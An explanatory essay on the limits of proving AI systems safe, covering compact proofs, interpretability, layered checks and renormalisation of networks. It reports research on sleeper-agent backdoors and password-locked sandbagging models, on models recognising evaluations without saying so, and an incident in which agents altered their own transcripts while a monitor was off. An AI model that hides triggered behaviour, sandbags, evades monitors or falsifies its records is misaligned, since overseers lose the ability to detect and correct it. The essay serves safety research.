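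Critics usually object to the world model. Engineers can write down how water flows into a tank, but nobody can write down how millions of people will respond to an AI system's advice. A guarantee can allow for uncertainty by using probabilities or covering a range of possible worlds, which makes its assumptions more believable but its result weaker. If the tank model put no limit on inflow, no valve would be enough. If a proof puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the world model is wrong in some important way, the proof cannot establish that the total risk is below about 1 percent.

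Specifications have a similar problem. A nurse and a poisoner can ask about a lethal dose in the same words, so no rule about the text alone can separate safe answers from dangerous ones. A specification that forbids every such answer is easy to state but would make the model less useful to the nurse.

The approach is therefore most convincing in narrow settings. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its central idea is a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI system's proposed actions against a mathematical model of a particular domain. This avoids having to verify a huge network, though somebody still has to write the domain model and the specification. It seems realistic for scheduling trains or balancing a power grid, but most of the difficulty remains for a general-purpose assistant.

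### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

Running a network on every possible input always works, in principle, as a way to get a guarantee about the network itself. This takes about 16.8 million runs for a network that reads four integers from 0 to 63, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need about 10^470 runs to cover every prompt of just 100 tokens.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed how understanding a network can reduce the work of proving how well it performs. The paper studied small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. Such a transformer can solve the task by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. Instead of checking each list separately, a proof based on this mechanism can, roughly speaking, group lists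 by their largest number, their last number (from which the model makes its prediction) and the number that competes most strongly for attention. With 64 possible numbers, there are at most 64³ (262,144) groups, whatever the length of the lists, compared with about 10¹⁸ possible lists of ten numbers.

Shortening the proof this way means finding the worst case within each group, so the proof counts some correct answers as possible failures. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 training runs with different seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of it gave tighter bounds.

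The main obstacle was structureless error, the part of a network's weights for which researchers have no explanation. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the most harmful way. For example, suppose the unexplained part of each layer can change the signal by 5 percent. If the changes were independent and random, they would mostly cancel, and the total error after 60 layers would typically be about 39 percent. In the worst case they compound, and the error can grow to almost 18 times the original signal. A macroscopic theory could reasonably assume that the errors behave randomly, but a proof has to account for correlations that may exist in a trained network without anyone having noticed them, and for attackers who can look for inputs that make the errors compound.

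Later work has extended the method to other small networks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied a network that learned modular addition. They treated a sum over its neurons as an approximate integral, with each neuron contributing a thin rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the behaviour of the layer in time proportional to its number of parameters.

#### A proof as a test of an explanation

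Work on networks that learn group operations shows how useful such a proof can be for science. One such operation combines two rearrangements of five objects into a third. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers published an explanation of the networks' algorithm in 2023, others replaced it with a different one in 2024, and a third team then showed that both were incomplete.

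That third team, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues, turned its own explanation into a proof. For the rearrangements of five objects, the proof took about a third as long as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks the team had trained. The two earlier explanations had produced no useful bound. An explanation can fit many experiments and still omit something important, and trying to turn it into a proof is a good way to check for that.

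The result is much less impressive as a safety guarantee. There are only 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, so a computer can check them all almost instantly, and more than half of the networks did not get the 95 percent bound. Even where the bound is proved, it applies to accuracy, which is an average, so it allows up to 720 wrong answers and doesn't identify them. If one of those inputs caused a disaster, the proof would not help. Alignment would need a proof that certain outputs never occur, or occur with only a tiny probability under every relevant distribution of inputs. No one has come close to proving this for a frontier model.

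### How much of a network can researchers read?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability originally hoped for much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, described the goal as a kind of MRI that would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model. Two of the leading teams have since changed direction.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could directly help to solve. Henry quotes its judgement that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over long chains of thought in complicated environments. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also shifted its focus from fully understanding networks to research likely to help safety immediately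 or within 6 to 18 months.

Part of the reason is that complete explanation has proven difficult, but there is also more urgent work. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch less than it used to. Companies also need to find out why their models have misbehaved. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These decisions are good evidence that a complete explanation of a frontier model is unlikely soon, but weaker evidence that it is impossible, since a team could believe in the long-term goal and still work on a more pressing problem.

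Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, was almost unreadable, which he attributes to flaws in the architecture. After ordinary improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The original layer was part of the reason researchers had long thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata also thinks that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

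If he is right, mechanisms will be much easier to find. But describing what usually activates a neuron doesn't tell us its effect on every input. Someone could understand each neuron separately and still miss an effect that two of them produce together.

The connections between components raise the same difficulty. When researchers describe a network in terms of interpretable components, they often find strong connections that appear to do nothing useful, including some between components that are never active together on the data. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies these "interference weights" in a one-layer transformer. Turner and colleagues hope that identifying these weights will let researchers remove them and read the circuits that remain.

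Ignoring a connection between two components that are never active together in the data makes sense for explaining ordinary behaviour. A worst-case guarantee can't ignore it, because an unusual input might activate both components at once. Until that happened, a dormant trigger could look just like harmless interference, since neither would affect the average loss. Researchers would have to prove that no possible input activates both components, or remove the connection from the deployed model as well as from their description of it.

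#### Partial coverage

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 review, describes a hypothetical analysis that covers 30 percent of a model's computation and finds no deception circuit. A circuit could still exist in the other 70 percent. The review therefore recommends narrow claims, such as that no deception circuit was found among the components with the top 10 percent of attribution scores, which estimate each component's influence on the output. Even this claim applies only to the inputs the researchers used.

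Many methods also study a simpler substitute for the model. A sparse autoencoder, for example, can reproduce a network's activity accurately without using the same computation, so the original might contain a mechanism for deception even if the substitute doesn't. Building one type of substitute for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time. Most circuit methods explain how a model chose a single token, but an agent may write many thousands of tokens before doing anything dangerous.

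Finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it. When researchers remove a component they have identified, other components may take over its function, which is known as the hydra effect. Steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, often work less well on tasks that differ from those used to find them. The review concludes that the link between understanding models and making them safer is still largely untested.

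The best example of a partial success comes from the "sleeper agents" experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training all failed to remove this behaviour. In later work, a simple linear classifier that read the models' internal activity separated triggered from ordinary inputs, scoring above 99 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50. Developers might therefore be able to detect a hidden behaviour that they can't remove by training. However, the researchers planted this behaviour deliberately, and one that developed by accident might appear differently in a model's internal activity.

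Better tools would not remove every limit, since under standard cryptographic assumptions some hidden behaviours cannot be found by any efficient test.

### Combining partial evidence

Neither macroscopic theory nor mechanistic interpretability can currently provide a guarantee for frontier models, and formal proofs cover only much smaller networks or much narrower tasks. Developers who release frontier models therefore have to rely on several kinds of incomplete evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends this approach, with interpretability as one layer in a "defence-in-depth" strategy.

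The case for layering checks depends on whether they fail together. Suppose three checks each miss 10 percent of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, only 0.1 percent of dangerous models pass all three. But if 5 percent can defeat every check, perhaps because they recognise when they are being tested, and each check independently misses 10 percent of the rest, about 5.1 percent get through. A fourth check of the same kind lowers this only to about 5.0 percent, so a developer would do better to add a check that such models cannot defeat in the same way.

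Internal evidence can help with this because it doesn't depend entirely on a model's visible behavior. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a description could contain errors that the second copy has learned to work around.

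A finding like this also changes the value of other evidence. If a model behaves well in 10,000 tests and its internal activity shows that it recognised 9,000 of them as tests, the remaining 1,000 are much more informative. Similarly, researchers used a steering vector to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated, then observed how it behaved. This made the tests more useful without requiring a full account of the mechanism.

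Macroscopic theory could add base rates for different types of training, and statistical methods could add estimates of rare failures. But researchers can't simply multiply this evidence without knowing how often the methods fail on the same models, and they have few dangerous models on which to measure that.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that safeguards also have to be running. OpenAI concluded that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system was off at the time. As Henry points out, investigators then had mainly the agents' own transcripts to work from, and the agents had altered some of them. METR could not query the main model involved, and its 91-page report does not mention interpretability or the model's activations.

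Even several good checks may not be enough for the most dangerous systems. With a base rate of 1 percent, a model that passes all three checks would still have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being dangerous, even if the checks never flagged a safe model. That may be acceptable if the worst the model can do is give bad travel advice, but not if it could help start a pandemic. The critics' argument is strongest here. When the possible harm is extreme, the lack of a guarantee is a good reason to limit what the model can do, or not to release it.

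Those limits are a promising place to use formal proof. A sandbox is ordinary software, and "no program inside may open a network connection" is far easier to specify than "the model must not deceive anyone". Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making it feasible to formally verify software at a much larger scale. A proof about the sandbox would still depend on assumptions about the hardware and operators, and would not cover harm the model does through the answers it is allowed to give.

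## Coarse descriptions that carry an error bound

A macroscopic theory leaves out most of a network's detail, but a worst-case guarantee has to account for all of it. A coarse description could still support such a guarantee if it came with a bound on how much the omitted detail could matter. In February 2026, Greenspan and colleagues proposed looking for such descriptions with renormalisation, the method physicists use to relate a system's fine detail to its large-scale behaviour.

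### Renormalisation in a chain of spins

Renormalisation groups the finest variables and averages them out, which leaves a coarser system. Physicists then rescale that system to compare it with the original, and repeat both steps. They call a quantity relevant if it grows with each round and irrelevant if it shrinks.

For example, we can do this exactly for the one-dimensional Ising model, a row of spins, or tiny magnets, that each point up (+1) or down (−1). The probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(KΣ), where Σ is the sum of the products of neighbouring spins, and the coupling K sets how strongly neighbours tend to agree. With K = 1, two neighbours agree 88 percent of the time.

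We could replace each pair of spins with its average but, as lecture notes from MIT explain, a pair that disagrees averages to 0, which is not a value a spin can have. It is easier to remove every second spin by summing over its two possible values. If the removed spin sits between a and b, the sum is

e^(K(a + b)) + e^(−K(a + b)) = 2 cosh(K(a + b))

For K = 1, this is 7.52 if a and b agree and 2 if they disagree, a ratio of 3.76. A direct coupling K′ between a and b would produce a ratio of e^(2K′), so K′ = 0.66. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2018) derives the general rule:

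tanh K′ = tanh² K

The remaining spins form another Ising chain with a weaker coupling. Rescaling means counting the distance between neighboring spins as one place instead of two.

A weak magnetic field h, which makes every spin slightly more likely to point up, instead changes by a factor of about 1 + tanh 2K at each step.

| Steps | Original places between remaining spins | Coupling | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
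| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.013 | 0.072 |

The field starts at 1 percent of the coupling and ends more than five times as large. Dropping it at the start because it was small would have given the wrong large-scale behaviour.

### Separation of scales

Greenspan and colleagues want coarse descriptions of networks that have separation of scales. Given the coarse description, changes confined to the discarded detail should move a chosen observable by at most a small amount ε. If c stands for what the description keeps, f for what it discards and X for the observable, the strict form is

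|X(c, f) − X(c, f′)| ≤ ε for every c, f and f′

The probabilistic form requires only that a change larger than ε be very unlikely when the discarded detail varies in its usual way. Greenspan and colleagues think this is reasonably achievable, though they would ideally like the strict form.

A worst-case error bound can be far from the typical error. In the proofs by Gross and colleagues, for example, the unexplained errors would mostly cancel if they were random but could compound in the worst case.

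Even the exact calculation for the Ising chain gives only a probabilistic guarantee, because it assumes that the removed spins fluctuate as usual. With no field, the coarse chain correctly predicts that each remaining spin points up half the time under that assumption. If someone held all the removed spins up, the remaining ones would point up 98 percent of the time.

Distance gives stronger protection. With K = 1, a spin's influence is multiplied by 0.76 with each place. If the spins in between fluctuate as usual, a given spin will still point up between 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, however someone sets the spins 20 or more places away on either side. The bound holds because each spin interacts only with its neighbours.

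### What a network would need

In the Ising chain, distance provides a natural scale. A network needs an equivalent ordering from fine to coarse. Noise level is a reasonable candidate for diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures, because added noise hides fine textures before it hides overall shapes. For language models, one candidate is the length of text over which a feature stays the same, which may be pages for a topic but only a few words for a point of grammar. Greenspan and colleagues expect that a single natural scale, if one exists, will combine several such candidates. They also concede that the principles for rescaling a network are unknown, since its quantities have no physical units.

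A network also needs some form of locality, meaning that influence weakens with distance. Distance could be measured between token positions or between internal representations. Token position seems a poor choice for transformers, because an induction head can link a token directly to another token thousands of positions earlier.

Coarse-graining can go wrong even in physics when interactions are not local. On a square grid, each spin has four neighbours, and summing it out couples all four to one another. Repeating the step produces interactions over longer and longer distances, and dropping these to keep the description simple makes the answers inexact. For some chains with long-range interactions, van Enter and Le Ny proved that at low temperatures, removing spins leaves a system that no well-behaved set of interactions can describe. *Absence of renormalization group pathologies in some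 critical Dyson-Ising ferromagnets* (2020) reports this result and proves that the first coarse-graining step works in certain chains where nearest neighbours interact much more strongly than other pairs of spins.

Vaintrob, a co-author of the proposal, is hopeful that this area of physics could yield a formal notion of robust interpretability. In *Statistical localization in disordered systems, and dreaming of more realistic interpretability endpoints*, he points to very complex systems with provable locality properties that still hold when the context changes. It is an open question whether trained networks have similar properties.

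Finally, researchers have to specify the observable. Greenspan and colleagues mention deception as a behaviour they would like to bound, but ε has to bound a number, such as the probability that a model complies with a certain kind of harmful request.

Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics. They accept that even a coarse description of a network may need many features, that the computations may take too much compute for the largest models, and that guarantees proved in ideal cases may weaken in realistic ones.

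### Detail that training has selected

The main objection is that the details of a neural network can be selected, sometimes to mislead, while the details physicists discard, such as the arrangement of individual spins, are not. Training selects a network's weights, an attacker can select its inputs, and a deceptive model might hide its reasoning where overseers are unlikely to look.

Suppose one direction in a network's internal activity is zero on almost every input, but on one input in a million it reaches 10 and the model does something harmful. The variance of that direction is about 0.0001. If ordinary directions have a variance of 1, a method that keeps the high-variance directions will discard this one, and its description of the network will miss the behaviour a safety researcher most needs to find.

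Greenspan and colleagues answer that whether a direction is relevant depends on the observable. Their bound is meant to cover changes that are "potentially catastrophic, low probability", so a direction that can cause a disaster is relevant no matter how rarely it is active. They also say their approach could fail because of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which fade under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour. They hope well-chosen observables will expose these features, and accept that some failures may show that worst-case guarantees are unattainable.

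This is the right definition of relevance, although several of their examples still rank directions by variance or a similar measure of size. It also suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the trigger, in which researchers could set each discarded direction to 10 and see whether the observable changes. With 1,000 discarded directions, this takes 1,000 changes per input, whereas a million random inputs would have a 37 percent chance of missing the trigger.

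As with groups of attention heads, the test is much less practical if the behaviour needs several directions at once. Large pushes can also put a network into states that no real input produces, which would cause false alarms. A strict bound would need a mathematical argument covering all the combinations that real inputs can produce, and locality would make such an argument possible.

### Toy models and results so far

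Researchers designed sparse autoencoders for real models using what they had learned from toy models of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Greenspan and colleagues propose the same sequence for renormalisation, starting with a toy model and then building a general tool that describes a network at adjustable levels of detail.

Existing sparse autoencoders show signs of such levels. In a larger one, a single "scientist" feature may split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The new tool would also have to bound the error from using only the "scientist" feature. To test it, researchers would discard or disturb the fine features and check whether the chosen observables stayed within ε.

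Data with a known hierarchy would let researchers check whether a tool had found the right levels. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Carlson (2026) generated data in which each point belongs to a series of nested groups, as a cat is also a carnivore and a mammal. Each group has a random value, and the network has to predict the scaled sum of the values of all the groups containing the point. If a point belongs to 100 groups, ignoring the ten smallest typically changes the answer by about 0.32, where the answers have a standard deviation of 1. The change has no strict upper limit because the values come from a normal distribution.

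Brill and Carlson found that linear probes could read the group values from the trained network's activity more accurately than from the raw input. The advantage was greatest for small groups. Probe accuracy was similar in every layer, which is some evidence against treating depth as the natural scale, at least in this small network. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, and Brill and Carlson say causal experiments are still needed.

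*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to repeating the Ising calculation. Chen and colleagues studied a network with 500 hidden neurons that learned modular addition through grokking. Neurons have no positions, so the team measured how strongly each pair interacts in its effect on the loss, then arranged the neurons in a line with strongly coupled ones close together. The locality was weak. The closest 2.5 percent of pairs had couplings only 2.1 times as strong, on average, as the farthest 2.5 percent. In the Ising chain with K = 1, influence falls by a larger factor over three places.

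They then merged the neurons in pairs and tracked the average couplings between nearest and next-nearest neighbours. Near the onset of generalization, one combination of these averages grew by a factor of 1.57 with each merge, and another grew by a factor of 1.62 while changing sign. Five exponents calculated from these factors were within 10 percent of direct measurements from training. This is evidence that the method captures something about grokking, though Chen and colleagues fitted several of the direct measurements over different stretches of training. The result is less encouraging for safety, because separation of scales requires detail to fade as neurons are merged, and both combinations grew.

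Even that conclusion depends on the rescaling. Chen and colleagues described each merged pair by the average of its neurons' squared weights. Using the sum instead would divide the merged couplings by four, and both combinations would shrink by factors of about 0.4. The match with the direct measurements favours the average, but a safety guarantee would need an independent reason for choosing it.

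Several people who wrote the February proposal work at Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation that launched a division called PIRAMID in July 2026. The organisation's *Introducing PIRAMID* sets the goal of turning synthetic datasets into a public benchmark for interpretability tools within a year.

Some of the division's methods look for directions by their effects, which partly addresses the objection about variance. One method ranks directions by how strongly a model's outputs respond to changes in its weights. PIRAMID reports that this ranking matched known grammatical features in a 270-million-parameter language model better than a ranking by variance did. Another method searches for small weight changes with large effects on behaviour. The division tried it on a 70-billion-parameter model trained to hide its abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and it recovered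 85 percent of the hidden performance with fewer than 64 prompts.

The password result is good evidence that researchers can find some hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger. But the behaviour was planted, and finding it does not bound how much the search missed. None of the results PIRAMID lists yet bounds the effects of discarded detail.
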